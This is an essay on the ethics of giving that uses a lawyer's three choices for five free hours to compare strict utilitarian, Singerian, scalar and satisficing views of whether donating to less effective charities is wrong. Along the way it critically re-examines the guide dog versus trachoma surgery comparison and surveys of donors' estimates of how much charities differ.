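# Is It Wrong to Give Less Effectively? Utilitarian Views, Their Rivals, and Moral Licensing

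## What is being asked, and how much charities differ

The ethics of giving asks whether people who can afford to help strangers must do so, how much they must give, and where. For decades philosophers argued mostly about the amount. Where to give has become a prominent question since about 2010, when effective altruism took shape. This movement and body of thought uses evidence and reasoning to find and carry out the ways of helping that do the most good. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, define effectiveness as the number of lives saved, or the amount of good otherwise done, with a given amount of resources. Only the good that a gift adds to what would have happened without it should count. Americans give about $500 billion a year and 23% of them volunteer, yet most donations go to charities that are not among the most effective. Philosophers disagree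 about whether people who give to less effective charities do anything wrong, and so do utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they produce.

A lawyer has five free hours. She can (A) keep them for leisure, (B) serve at a local food bank, or (C) work those hours and give the pay to a highly effective charity. Suppose that C does far more good than B. Whether real volunteering compares so badly with donating is a separate, factual question. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Money* describes an earlier version of this case, which he calls a very old puzzle in economics. A lawyer spends an hour volunteering at a soup kitchen, although her pay for one more hour at the office would hire someone to work at the kitchen for five. Yudkowsky accepts the hour of volunteering if she needs it to stay motivated, provided she also donates some of what she earns.

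In *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), the philosopher Theron Pummer uses an example with money instead of time. A donor has $1,000 and can keep it, give it to a charity that does some good, or give it to one that does much more. Both gifts cost the donor the same. For the lawyer, C might be a greater sacrifice than B, since she could come home refreshed from the food bank but exhausted from five more hours of contracts. An argument that works for the $1,000 may therefore not apply to her.

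### Worse, wrong, blameworthy

Someone who wonders whether the lawyer was right to go to the food bank could be asking any of four questions. Is B worse than C? Is B wrong? Does she deserve blame for it? Does the choice show a flaw in her character?

"Worse" here compares outcomes from an impartial point of view. In Pummer's example, you eat an ice cream while five distant people die in pain, which you don't know about and which has nothing to do with your ice cream. In the alternative, neither happens. The first outcome may be better for you, but it is worse impartially. B is worse than C in the same sense, and this does not yet imply anything about duty.

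An act is wrong if it breaks a moral requirement. Strict utilitarians think it is always wrong to do less good than one could, but most people think it is sometimes permissible. Such a permission is called a *moral option*. Pummer bases these permissions on what a person would lose by doing more, including any loss to their well-being, desires, projects, personal concerns or relationships. For example, you may refuse to save a drowning child if you would lose both legs, but not if you would only muddy your shoes.

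Moral options make room for *supererogatory* acts, which are good but go beyond duty. If the lawyer may keep her five hours, then working them for charity is supererogatory. Much of the dispute is about whether it follows that serving at the food bank, which also does more good than leisure, is supererogatory too. One can hold that A is permissible and C admirable, but that B is wrong if C would have required no greater sacrifice.

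Blame is a judgment of the person, and a person can do wrong without deserving it. A lawyer with every reason to think that charities are much alike has an excuse that a better informed one lacks. A person can also deserve blame for a permissible act. Pummer takes from Frances Kamm, another philosopher, the case of a bystander who diverts a runaway train away from five people and on to a sidetrack because someone he dislikes is trapped there. Diverting the train may be permissible, but we would still think badly of him for his reason. One afternoon at a food bank is poor evidence of any character trait except kindness. A lawyer who knows that C would do far more, and who picks B every time because people can see her doing it, could more reasonably be called vain, even if each afternoon was permissible on its own.

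### What "licensing" can mean

Psychologists use "moral licensing" to mean a proposed effect in which doing something good makes a person more likely to behave less well afterwards. The phrase also suggests that a good deed earns moral permission to do so. Suppose the lawyer serves at the food bank on Saturday and on Sunday turns down a friend's appeal for a malaria charity. The psychological claim is that she would have been more likely to say yes if she had stayed at home on Saturday. Experiments can test claims of this kind. The moral claim is that Saturday's work made Sunday's refusal permissible. Either claim could be true without the other. She might be more likely to refuse after volunteering but have no more right to, or she might have earned the right to refuse and give anyway.

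Pummer leaves room for a limited version of the moral claim. He thinks people who have already made very large sacrifices to do good may be exempt from making even small further ones, but that the vast majority of affluent people are not in this position. Because the exemption would depend on sacrifice, an enjoyable Saturday would do little to earn it, even if she felt virtuous afterwards.

### The guide dog comparison

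None of this would matter much if charities were nearly equal. A donor who passes over a charity 1.5 times as effective as the one she picks does a third less good than she could have. If the charity she passes over is 100 times as effective, she does 99% less.

The best-known example of a gap on the larger scale comes from *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013). Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded the giving organisation Giving What We Can, imagined a budget of $40,000 for fighting blindness. In the United States it would pay for one guide dog and the training for both dog and recipient. In Africa, at less than $20 a patient, it would pay for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people of blindness from trachoma, an infection that scars the eyelids until the lashes turn inward and scrape the eye. Ord cited a cost of $7.14 per operation and a cure rate of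 77%, which comes to about $18.50 to cure both eyes. If people matter equally, he concluded, buying the guide dog squanders about 99.95% of the value the money could have produced. He called the example simplified and unrealistic, because health budgets rarely involve a choice between treating people in a rich country and treating people in a poor one.

Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that affluent people have a duty to relieve distant suffering, brought the comparison to a wide audience in a 2013 TED talk, where he said that curing someone blinded by trachoma costs $20 to $50. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017), objected that surgery can prevent blindness from trachoma but cannot reverse it. The charity evaluator GiveWell had explained years earlier that not every operation prevents a case of blindness. *Surgeries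 performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* (2009) starts from a cost of $20 to $60 per operation and assumes that the condition returns in half of patients. If half of those with the condition would otherwise go blind, preventing one case costs $80 to $240. If only one in twenty would, it costs well over $1,000. GiveWell had looked for the true proportion without success, and in another post it listed the weak evidence on this point among its reasons for not focusing on trachoma.

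Comments under the forum post showed that its correction also needed correcting. Singer replied that he had misspoken and should have said "preventing", that his figure came from Ord, and that he usually told audiences one guide dog costs as much as preventing 400 to 1,600 cases of blindness. An infectious disease doctor, who disclosed that she was married to Ord, pointed out that the source for the figure concerned surgery for a late stage of the disease, when the lashes already touch the eye and blindness is much more likely. She was comfortable with a figure of about $100 a case. The post's author added the doctor's estimate to the text and admitted to having checked too little before publishing. Singer conceded that he had not examined Ord's numbers closely enough. He suggested either dropping the example or using GiveWell's rough new estimate that cataract surgery, a different operation,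 costs $1,000 for each severe visual impairment reversed.

Most effective altruists have since dropped the comparison, according to Jeff Kaufman's *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023). He approves mainly because a listener moved by the comparison will ask where to send money, and no charity doing eye surgery has a high-quality evaluation. The nearest alternative he found was vitamin A supplements, which by his reading of GiveWell's figures prevent a case of blindness for about $3,000.

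| Basis of the estimate | Cost per case | Cases for the price of one $40,000 guide dog |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, trachoma surgery | under $20 | over 2,000 |
| GiveWell, if half would otherwise go blind | $80–240 | about 170–500 |
| Doctor's comment in the 2017 exchange | about $100 | about 400 |
| GiveWell, if one in twenty would go blind | well over $1,000 | fewer than 40 |
| Cataract surgery, as cited by Singer | about $1,000 | 40 |
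| Vitamin A supplements, per Kaufman | about $3,000 | about 13 |

The rows do not all measure the same benefit, and the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 100. Still, even 13 to one is a large gap, and that ratio does not count the advantage of being able to see over having a guide dog. The example illustrates which option does more good, but the ratio is not reliable enough to quote.

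Effective altruists now tend to compare the roughly $5,000 it takes to save a life through malaria nets with what rich governments will pay to save a citizen's life, which one commenter in the 2017 exchange put at over $1 million. The evidence is firmer for the lower figure. But the higher figure describes government spending, so the comparison does not identify any charity that a donor would be wrong to choose.

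### What experts and donors believe

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities’ effectiveness*, asked people how many times as many lives per dollar the most effective charity helping the world's poorest saves as an average one. Among 168 Americans recruited online, the median answer was 2. When the researchers instead asked how much money the average charity would need to match what the best one does with $1,000, the median answer implied a ratio of 1.5. The median was 2 among 200 people recruited on the Oxford campus, 50 among 861 effective altruists, and 100 among 45 experts in fields such as health economics, international development and charity evaluation.

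The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 14 to 200, and one expert said 450,000. The group was small and recruited partly by asking experts to name others, and the researchers warned them that the question might be underspecified. The figure of 100 is therefore a summary of informed opinion, not a measurement. The contrast with ordinary donors is harder to dismiss, since three quarters of the Americans gave a ratio below 3 when asked the same question directly.

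Later polls of the public gave similar results. The Happier Lives Institute (2025), a research group that ranks charities by the happiness they produce, surveyed 1,999 Americans through the platform Prolific about charities of every kind, and their median estimate of the gap was 3 times. It also cites a 2024 poll of 1,059 Australians on global health programmes, with an average response of 1.44. The institute's own estimates of the true gap vary widely. A single page puts its top five charities at both about 131 times and about 1,000 times a typical charity in a country like Britain, and reaches 3,300 by comparing its best charity with "quick calculations" for guide dogs and homelessness programmes. The same page asks readers to fund the institute's research. The review behind these numbers, *WHR Chapter 8* of the World Happiness Report (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025), estimates that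 the best charities in its sample are hundreds of times better per dollar than others. It found no published evaluations of large, well-known charities, so the figure for a "typical" charity in any such ratio is mostly guesswork.

If most donors think the gap is small, many of them have the excuse of ignorance, but ignorance seems to explain only part of what they do. Caviola and colleagues had 423 people divide an imaginary $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Of those told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything, compared with 56% of those told that it was 100 times as effective. Even in the second group, more than four in ten gave $40 to a charity they had just learned was a hundredth as effective. Part of the reason may be a norm that Schubert and Caviola describe, by which most people see no obligation to put the most effective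 causes first.

### How far to trust the ratios

The large differences in effectiveness cited in this field usually come from tables of health programmes. Ord used a table that ranked 108 programmes by the disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) they averted per $1,000. DALYs add years of life lost to years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. Ord noted that errors could exaggerate this spread, but replied that if the best programme were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as effective as the worst.

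80,000 Hours, which gives career advice in the spirit of effective altruism, discusses those errors most fully in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023). Programmes at the top of a table usually owe their position to lucky measurements as well as real merit, so later estimates tend to fall (regression to the mean). In the table Ord used, malaria nets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. GiveWell's figures for 2022 imply about 6, partly because the best opportunities had gone. Comparing results in hindsight also exaggerates the differences that anyone could have predicted. If one of a thousand lottery tickets wins the whole prize, the results differ enormously even though every ticket was worth the same when it was bought.

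Another problem is that neither the experts nor the public were told what "average" meant. In the table Ord used, the top 2.5% of programmes do about 50 times as well as the median programme but only 11 times as well as the mean, because a few excellent ones pull the mean up. A donor who picks at random can expect the mean. Taking all this into account, 80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable programmes within one problem area are 3 to 10 times as effective as the mean, and that including programmes too hard to measure might raise the figure to 10, or perhaps 100. It grants that one could reasonably prefer the experts' figure of 100. Pummer points out that all these ratios describe the average good done per dollar, while a donor needs to know how much good her own dollars would add.

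Even at a ratio of 3, a donor who gives to an average charity forgoes two thirds of the good she could do. The lawyer is choosing between a local food bank and a charity that may work in another country on another problem, and the gaps between such charities are probably wider. In the data that 80,000 Hours collected, the top 2.5% of British public health programmes yield fewer healthy years for the money than the mean programme in poor countries. Those data do not cover food banks, though, so the claim that the other charity would do "far more good" than the lawyer's food bank is an inference from evidence about other programmes.

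## The strict utilitarian view: anything less than the best is wrong

Strict utilitarians think the lawyer acts wrongly whether she stays at home or goes to the food bank. Their view is a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by the value of their outcomes. Let V(x) be the total well-being, including her own, that results if she does x. Then x is right if and only if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every act y that she could do instead. Any other act is wrong, and if two acts tie for best she may do either. Alastair Norcross writes in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* that consequentialists have mostly drawn the line between right and wrong in this way since at least the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, but he thinks they should stop.

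Some defenders have called the principle self-evident, but that gives doubters little reason to accept it. A better argument starts from ordinary ideas about rationality. Richard Yetter Chappell writes in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that once we have identified the right goals, it seems rational to achieve them as well as we can. Suppose that well-being is the only thing that matters. The lawyer has reasons to go to the food bank, since people will eat better and she will enjoy the company. But these are reasons only because they add to someone's well-being, so V already includes them. C adds more well-being, so she has no reason left to prefer B.

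J. J. C. Smart argued in *Utilitarianism For and Against* that any rule-based ethics that ignores consequences must, in some possible cases, prescribe avoidable misery. A view that merely permits B prescribes nothing, so this charge does not strictly apply to it, but it does allow misery that the lawyer could have prevented.

One can resist the argument in two ways. The first is to deny that well-being is the only source of reasons. The second is to agree that the lawyer has most reason to do C but deny that she *must* do it, since nothing said so far shows that people must do what they have most reason to do.

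### Uncertainty and the cost of searching

Nobody knows V in advance, so many utilitarians instead use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Suppose a donor can choose from three charities. Charity X will certainly do 60 units of good. One of Y and Z will do 100 units and the other none, and she cannot find out which. Giving to X is certain not to be the best option, so it is wrong if actual results determine what is right. But its expected value is 60, against 50 for Y or Z, so the expected-value version counts it as right, and a sensible person who cared only about results would choose it.

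Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that, for a utilitarian, it is always wrong knowingly to do anything except what one believes will most promote universal happiness. A lawyer who thinks that the food bank does the most good has not broken this rule, even if that belief is false. Underestimating the gap between charities, as most donors do, is less of a defence. A donor who does so but still believes that another charity is better than the one she picks is knowingly doing less good than she could.

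Searching for a better charity takes time that could itself do good. Suppose the lawyer's five hours are worth 100 units at C, or 20 units an hour. If she spends one hour searching, the other four are worth only 80 at C. The search is worthwhile only if it turns up a charity more than 25% better than C, or if she can use what she learns for later gifts. So if she already knows several well-evaluated charities, she should probably pick one and get to work. If she knows only the food bank, where five hours are worth 1 unit, an hour spent finding C is well worth it, because her remaining four hours would then be worth 80. On the expected-value version of strict utilitarianism, someone who stops searching at the sensible point has done nothing wrong, even if she misses a slightly better charity.

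### Zero, one and a hundred

If A has a value of 0, B a value of 1 and C a value of 100, then A falls short of the best by 100 and B by 99. These numbers are invented, and they already include the effects on the lawyer, such as her tiredness after five more hours of contracts. Both A and B are wrong, and by almost the same amount, because volunteering closes 1% of the gap between doing nothing and the best option.

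How close she stands to the person who does nothing depends heavily on the ratio between C and B, which is uncertain for real charities:

| Value of C, if A = 0 and B = 1 | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Share of the distance from A to C that B covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 67% |

At a ratio of 1.5, roughly what many donors believe it to be, the volunteer is closer to the best giver than to the person on the sofa, but B is still wrong in every row.

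Most people find the top row surprising, and Sidgwick's explanation is still a good one. He observed that we naturally compare people with an average standard, not with our highest ideal, and admire whatever rises above the average. Most Americans do not volunteer, so an afternoon at the food bank puts the lawyer ahead of most of her neighbours. Strict utilitarians instead compare her choice with the best option she had. The row is probably also surprising because she meets the people she feeds, whereas nobody at the food bank will ever meet the people C would have helped.

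The word "wrong" makes the result sound odder still. On any view with a single cut-off, Norcross remarks, "a moral miss is as good as a mile". Serving soup, watching television and robbing the food bank's till all fall on the same side of the line. But a strict utilitarian can also rank wrong acts by their value, and robbing the till would come far below the other two. It would therefore be a mistake for the lawyer to conclude that she might as well stay at home, because B is still better than A by 1. Nor is volunteering wrong in itself. If her firm had no extra paid work to offer, C would not be available and B would be the right act. (Her not feeling like doing C does not make it unavailable.)

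### Singer's two principles

The most influential argument for a demanding duty to give does not assume utilitarianism. Peter Singer wrote "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" in November 1971, when cyclone, civil war and poverty had left at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute, and published it the following year. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* reprints the essay with a later postscript. It contains two principles:

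- The strong principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- The moderate principle: if we can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer argued that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, since muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. He thought the same reasoning applies to a distant famine. Distance does not matter, because any principle of impartiality rules it out as a reason for caring less. Nor does it matter that millions of other people could also help. A donor would need to give only £5 if everyone were giving £5 and that was enough for the refugees, but Singer pointed out that not everyone is giving. He concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty rather than an act of generosity, and that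 it is wrong to buy clothes for the sake of fashion instead.

The principles differ most on how much to give. Under the strong principle, people must give until another gift would cause them or their dependents as much suffering as it relieves, which Singer called the level of marginal utility. They would then be little better off than the refugees. Under the moderate principle, they could perhaps stop earlier, because reducing one's family to that level might itself be significantly bad. Singer thought even the moderate principle would slow down or end the consumer society. He saw no good reason to prefer the moderate principle to the strong one, and in the postscript he called it too weak because people can too easily avoid the duty by deciding that their luxuries are morally significant.

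Neither principle mentions the best charity. The *Study Guide* to the essay on Utilitarianism.net introduces effectiveness through the factual premise that we can prevent suffering and death by donating to effective charities. A gift that prevents none does not fulfill the duty. This leaves open whether a gift fulfills it by preventing some when another gift would have prevented far more.

The strong principle counts against B, because doing C means giving up only 1 unit of good, which is not comparable to 100. If C were worth only 1.1, the good the lawyer gave up would be comparable, and the principle would not clearly require her to switch, although the maximising criterion would. The moderate principle, read literally, does not apply even in the original case, because feeding hungry people is surely morally significant and she would have to sacrifice that to do C. Singer writes in his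 postscript that aid should be of whatever type is most effective, and he argues in the essay that anyone who thinks population control is the best way to prevent famine should fund that instead of food relief.

The strong principle is also narrower than strict utilitarianism because it applies only when there is something bad to prevent. In a world without serious suffering, it would not require people to work full time at making one another slightly happier. Singer accepted that in the present world it requires close to full-time work against suffering, allowing for people becoming less effective when they exhaust themselves.

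### Calling an act wrong without blaming anyone

A strict utilitarian doesn't have to condemn volunteers, because blaming someone is itself an act, and its effects determine whether it is right. Sidgwick applied this reasoning to praise in a passage that Norcross quotes, saying that when utilitarians praise a quality they should consider "not the usefulness of the quality, but the usefulness of the praise".

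Sidgwick saw that this would often favour leniency. He thought that utilitarians, strictly speaking, cannot distinguish duty from excellence, since doing the best one can *is* one's duty. But he thought it useful to keep the distinction when judging others, because people need praise as well as blame to do as well as they can, and because remorse is painful, which for a utilitarian counts against causing it. He therefore thought it reasonable to praise any conduct that does more for happiness than an average person's would, while trying to raise the average over time. By this standard, a utilitarian could sincerely thank the lawyer for her afternoon at the food bank and still think she should have done something else.

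Singer considered a related argument, which he attributed to Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson: if a moral code is too demanding, people may stop obeying even the rules against murder. He called this an empirical question and thought such a breakdown unlikely. He noted that people's sense of what is realistic depends on what those around them do, so where everyone regards a rich man who gives 5% as very generous, a proposal to give half will sound absurd. He added that the argument concerns only what we should require of others and does not change what each of us ought to do.

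The same reasoning can also favour blame. Suppose that telling the lawyer she did wrong will either move her to C, a gain of 99, or put her off helping altogether, a loss of 1. Among a hundred such volunteers, the gains and losses balance if one switches to C and the other ninety-nine stop helping. If C is worth only 3, one in three must switch. These calculations leave out hurt feelings, onlookers' reactions and whatever else the volunteers might have given later, so we can't use them to judge real criticism. But they show that a strict utilitarian has no objection in principle to blaming people who help ineffectively.

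Utilitarianism can also favor blaming the innocent. Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Making her a scapegoat would produce slightly more well-being than leaving her alone. A utilitarian must judge it better to punish her, but it would be absurd to say that she had therefore done something wrong. Norcross concludes that utilitarians cannot define wrongness by the usefulness of blame. Chappell agrees, but thinks that a person can deserve blame whether or not expressing it is useful.

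### Does the view demand too much?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes two standard objections to consequentialism. One is that it permits too much, such as killing one innocent person to save two. The other is that it demands too much, since there is no limit to what a person must give up when others would gain more. The demandingness objection applies to the lawyer. If C is obligatory this Saturday, it is probably obligatory next Saturday too, and she may never have a free afternoon again.

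Most people share the intuition behind the objection. Shelly Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, replied that the intuition still needs a justification, and that one is hard to find. Defenders of ordinary morality have to explain why people may sometimes refuse to make a sacrifice, why they may still make it if they wish, and why they must sometimes help anyway. Kagan argued that existing accounts explained only part of this. David Heyd had claimed that reasons to pursue one's own ends and reasons to promote the general good cannot be compared in strength. That would explain why the lawyer is free to choose, but it would also mean that nobody is obliged to save a life, even when the sacrifice is trivial. Thomas Nagel had claimed that personal reasons, such as a wish to become a first-rate pianist, can outweigh impartial ones. But if the pianist's reasons to practise are stronger,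 it is hard to see why she may give up the piano to help others.

David Sobel recounts another of Kagan's arguments, about harm, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*. Samuel Scheffler had proposed letting people give their own interests extra weight, say by multiplying them by some number. Kagan asked why, if a large enough loss to me then excuses my letting a stranger die, an equal loss doesn't excuse my killing one. Almost everyone who finds the duty to give too demanding accepts that they may not murder a rich uncle, however much they need the inheritance. So the size of the sacrifice alone cannot explain why a duty to aid seems excessive when an equally demanding ban on harming does not. Liam Murphy drew the same conclusion.

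In Sobel's own example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one, while Sally will die without a transplant. The objection is that consequentialism demands too much of Joe if it requires him to donate. But a morality that lets him refuse leaves Sally to bear a greater cost, her death, so Sobel asks why that morality isn't too demanding on her. The usual answer is that it doesn't *require* her to do anything; it only permits something to happen to her. Sobel replies that this answer already treats required costs as more important than permitted ones, which a consequentialist denies. The objection therefore assumes that consequentialism has been rejected, and cannot be the reason for rejecting it. Counting the costs over a whole lifetime doesn't help the objection either because, he notes, if everyone complied fully with consequentialism, the average person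 would do at least as well as under any rival.

This is a strong argument about where the burden of proof lies, but it does not show that required and permitted costs are equivalent. Defenders of the objection, as Chappell describes them, reply that only Joe has to decide whether to bear the cost, so we can ask only of him whether he has sufficient reason to comply or would deserve blame for refusing. Sobel allows that the objection may be a sign of a real problem. Murphy thinks the problem is unfairness, because strict consequentialism makes some people take up burdens that others have shirked. Singer's £5 donor is in that situation, and Singer thought her obligation grew because others were not giving.

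The demandingness objection is much weaker when applied to *where* people give. Pummer's donor, for whom the better gift costs no more than the lesser one, cannot object that switching demands too much. The lawyer has a somewhat better case, but only the difference between the two afternoons counts as her sacrifice. Both could say that losing the choice of a cause is itself a burden. Sobel grants that some philosophers count having fewer options as a demand, whatever its effect on well-being, although Murphy concluded that it deserves no separate weight. One can therefore reject the strict view of how much people must give and still be left with its conclusion that the donor who picks the lesser charity acts wrongly.

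### A line just below the best

Peter Railton's objection applies even when the best act requires no sacrifice. In a 1988 passage that *Imperfectly Right* (2007) quotes at length, he argued that putting the boundary between right and wrong "infinitesimally below the very best action possible" conflicts with any ordinary understanding of "right". He wrote that "wrong" marks a kind of discontinuity and clearly applies only to acts far enough below normal expectations to warrant real criticism. Suppose a donor knows of a charity worth 100 but gives to one worth 99.9. On the strict view she has acted wrongly, just as she would have if she had given nothing. Chappell adds the example of getting worked up over a lost penny in Utopia. He also compares the strict view with its mirror image, on which only the very *worst* option is wrong. That view would be silly, and it is not obvious why a line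 at the top of the scale should be any less arbitrary than one at the bottom.

The objection is convincing for near misses, but B falls short by 99 units out of 100. The lawyer could still pass Railton's test, which refers to normal expectations, because people don't normally expect one another to spend a free Saturday earning money for charity. By that measure she has done better than expected. But expectations can change, as Singer insisted, and in a society where most professionals gave this way, spending the afternoon as she did might fall far enough below the norm to count as wrong.

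A strict utilitarian can reply that "wrong" was never meant as censure. Railton himself suggested that utilitarians use "right" as a term of art. On this reading, calling B wrong means that choosing it was a mistake, because the lawyer had decisive reasons to choose C. Chappell objects that this leaves the claim without substance. All consequentialists agree that we have most reason to choose the best option, including those who would lower the line between right and wrong or abolish it, and he finds it unclear what a maximiser adds by also calling that option obligatory. Some maximisers seem content to add nothing. He notes that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer treat "what ought I to do?" as equivalent to "what do I have most reason to do?" If the strict verdict means only this, a utilitarian who thinks the lawyer was permitted to go to the food bank can accept it too.

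## Graded and pluralist utilitarian views

Several views agree with the strict utilitarian that C is the lawyer's best option but deny that this makes B wrong. Scalar utilitarians rank options as better or worse without classifying any as right or wrong, while satisficing utilitarians require only that an option be good enough. Deontic pluralists think that "right" has several legitimate senses, so B can be right in one sense but not in another. Value pluralists instead question whether well-being is the only thing that makes an outcome good. If it isn't, C may not be the best option.

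### A scale without a line

Scalar utilitarians hold that acts are only better or worse than one another. Michael Slote developed the idea in 1985, and Norcross, its main defender since then, thinks utilitarians should "reject the notion that morality issues demands at all".

His central argument concerns two donors with the same income. Suppose everyone must give at least 10%. Smith is wavering between 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. In each case the extra 1% is $5,000, and a utilitarian has time to talk to only one of them. She wants money to reach people who need it, and $5,000 does as much good from Jones as from Smith. So she should be indifferent about which of them to talk to, even though Smith is choosing between wrong and right while Jones is choosing between a generous gift and a slightly more generous one.

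Norcross then offers a harder case for anyone who wants to keep a line between right and wrong. If crossing the line matters in itself, it must be able to make up for at least a small loss of good. Suppose the line is a donation of $10,000. Smith is deciding whether to give $9,000 or $10,000, and Jones whether to give $7,999 or $9,000. Jones will do wrong either way, but persuading him to give the larger amount raises $1,001, while persuading Smith raises only $1,000. Norcross thinks no utilitarian would consider it more important to persuade Smith.

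The argument counts against the line wherever it is drawn, including at the very top, where strict utilitarians draw it. Norcross regards all such lines as conventions. In a race, we care more about who finishes first and second than about who finishes seventh and eighth, but we also give medals to the first three, and we could just as easily honour those three equally.

So the scalar utilitarian says that B is better than A by 1 and that C is better than B by 99, but doesn't say which of them is right. She judges the lawyer less harshly than someone who holds the strict view, but she still cares what the lawyer does. Someone who could either persuade a neighbour to get off the sofa and help at the food bank, or persuade the lawyer to switch from B to C, would do 99 times as much good by persuading the lawyer.

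Norcross argues that a theory can guide people without setting out what they must do, because other reasons already guide us by degrees. If cauliflower is better for me than pizza, I have a reason to eat it, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. He also allows that a society might be happier if its members believed in a sharp line. In *Morality by degrees*, Norcross (2020) adds that many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength.

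### Wrong compared with what?

People will go on calling acts wrong, so a scalar utilitarian needs some account of what they mean. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) argues that an act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative. The context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate, much as it determines what counts as tall. Steve Nash, at six feet three, is tall for a Canadian man but not for a professional basketball player.

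If the lawyer's neighbours are wondering whether she should have stayed on the sofa, they are comparing her afternoon with A, and their claim that it was right is true. Effective altruists who compare it with C can also truly call it wrong. The two groups agree about what she did and how much good came of it.

The standard set by a conversation can be very low. Norcross imagines two admirers of Ayn Rand who sit by a pond discussing one of her novels while several children drown. By the standard of their conversation, it may be true that letting the children drown is "permissible". But it is true in every conversation that saving them would have been much better, and that it would have been better if the two had been inclined to call their behaviour wrong. Norcross adds that we can try to change the standards people use. A donor does this when she gets her friends used to comparing each charity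 with the best one.

Kagan (2025) objected in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, a discussion of the book in *Utilitas*, that the two halves of the theory are inconsistent. If scalar utilitarianism rejects every account of rightness, it must reject Norcross's own. If it only excludes accounts of rightness from the core of the theory, a strict utilitarian can agree and still hold that only the best act is right. Norcross replied that maximisers and satisficers are arguing over one property, rightness, and that he denies there is any such property. On his account, "right" refers to different properties in different conversations, as "here" refers to different places. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that his account of the word gives the lawyer no reason to care whether her act counts as right. Chappell similarly objects that a merely conventional boundary is not something an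 agent should care about.

Kagan also thinks that the case of Smith and Jones proves less than it seems to. He grants that the line gives *you* no reason to persuade Smith first, but he thinks it should matter to Smith whether Smith acts rightly. For Kagan, "morality requires this act" means that the reasons for the act are decisive, so anyone who does something else is making a mistake. Being required is a fact about how the reasons add up, not a further reason to do the act.

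Norcross had anticipated part of this with a first-person case. You wake with a hangover and remember that you faced two decisions yesterday. A friend talked you into the better option in one, and you chose the worse option in the other, but you can't remember which was which. In the first decision, the better option was 10 units better than the worse one and was the best available. In the second, it was 11 units better, but still not as good as something you had already ruled out. If you are a utilitarian, you should hope your friend influenced the second decision, even though you would then have done the wrong thing both times.

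The case shows that a utilitarian shouldn't value acting rightly for its own sake, which Kagan can accept, but it doesn't show that there are no mistakes. Norcross replies that if perfectly conforming to morality means acting on the strongest balance of reasons, his arguments against maximising apply again. The remaining dispute is whether "decisive" adds anything to "strongest". The lawyer can probably ignore it, because on either view she has most reason to do C.

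Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, argues that how demanding a theory is depends on how often it gives us most reason, all things considered, to do burdensome things, and that what it calls those things is secondary. A harsh law that everyone ignores, for example, is not demanding in practice. Scalar utilitarians don't want to treat murder for profit leniently, so they say we have as much reason to avoid it because it is very bad as we would if it were wrong. The same reasoning implies that we have as much reason to donate our spare income as we do on the strict view. If Case is right, scalar utilitarians can avoid accusing the lawyer of wrongdoing, but her reasons for choosing C are as strong as they are on the strict view.

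### Doing enough good

Satisficing utilitarians still distinguish permissible acts from wrong ones, but they set a lower standard: an act is permissible if it does enough good, even if another would do more. In economics, satisficing means ending a search once you find something good enough, which a strict utilitarian can accept. Slote's 1984 proposal was more radical because it let people choose a worse option after they had found a better one, even if the better one required no extra sacrifice.

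The threshold for doing enough could be a share of the best available result, and Slote suggested that some percentage might serve. But B achieves only 1% of what C does, so the share would have to be 1% or lower for the lawyer's afternoon to count as enough. The same rule would then let someone who could easily save a hundred people save only one. A fixed amount avoids that result, but the good an act does is not always proportional to how burdensome it is, a problem Weber (2025) calls incongruity in *When Enough Is Not Enough*. A low threshold lets people refuse to do something easy with wonderful results, while a high one may require them to do something very hard for a result barely better than that of an easier act.

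Worse, the view permits waste. Chappell repeats a story from Tim Mulgan in which Achilles can magically lift any number of people out of poverty, but picks a number smaller than the total and declares the outcome good enough. Slater's *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* recounts another of Mulgan's cases, in which a runaway trolley is carrying ten people towards a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag on to the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob, whose body would fall in the way. Shooting Bob would save ten people but kill one, which is about 90% of the good you could have done, so the view permits it if 90% is enough.

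Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, generalised the problem. He formulated several versions of the view and argued that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome *in order to prevent* a better one. Suppose the lawyer's firm is about to send her bonus to a charity where it will do 100 units of good, but she redirects it to one where it will do 60. If 50 units is enough, she has done nothing wrong, even though she deliberately reduced the good done by 40 units and gained nothing by it.

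Some satisficers had appealed to the agent's sacrifice to avoid the objection that their view permits gratuitous waste, but Bradley argued that these attempts also failed. In his view, satisficers still had to show that satisficing is needed to solve some problem and find a version that doesn't permit such waste.

### Capping the effort instead of the good

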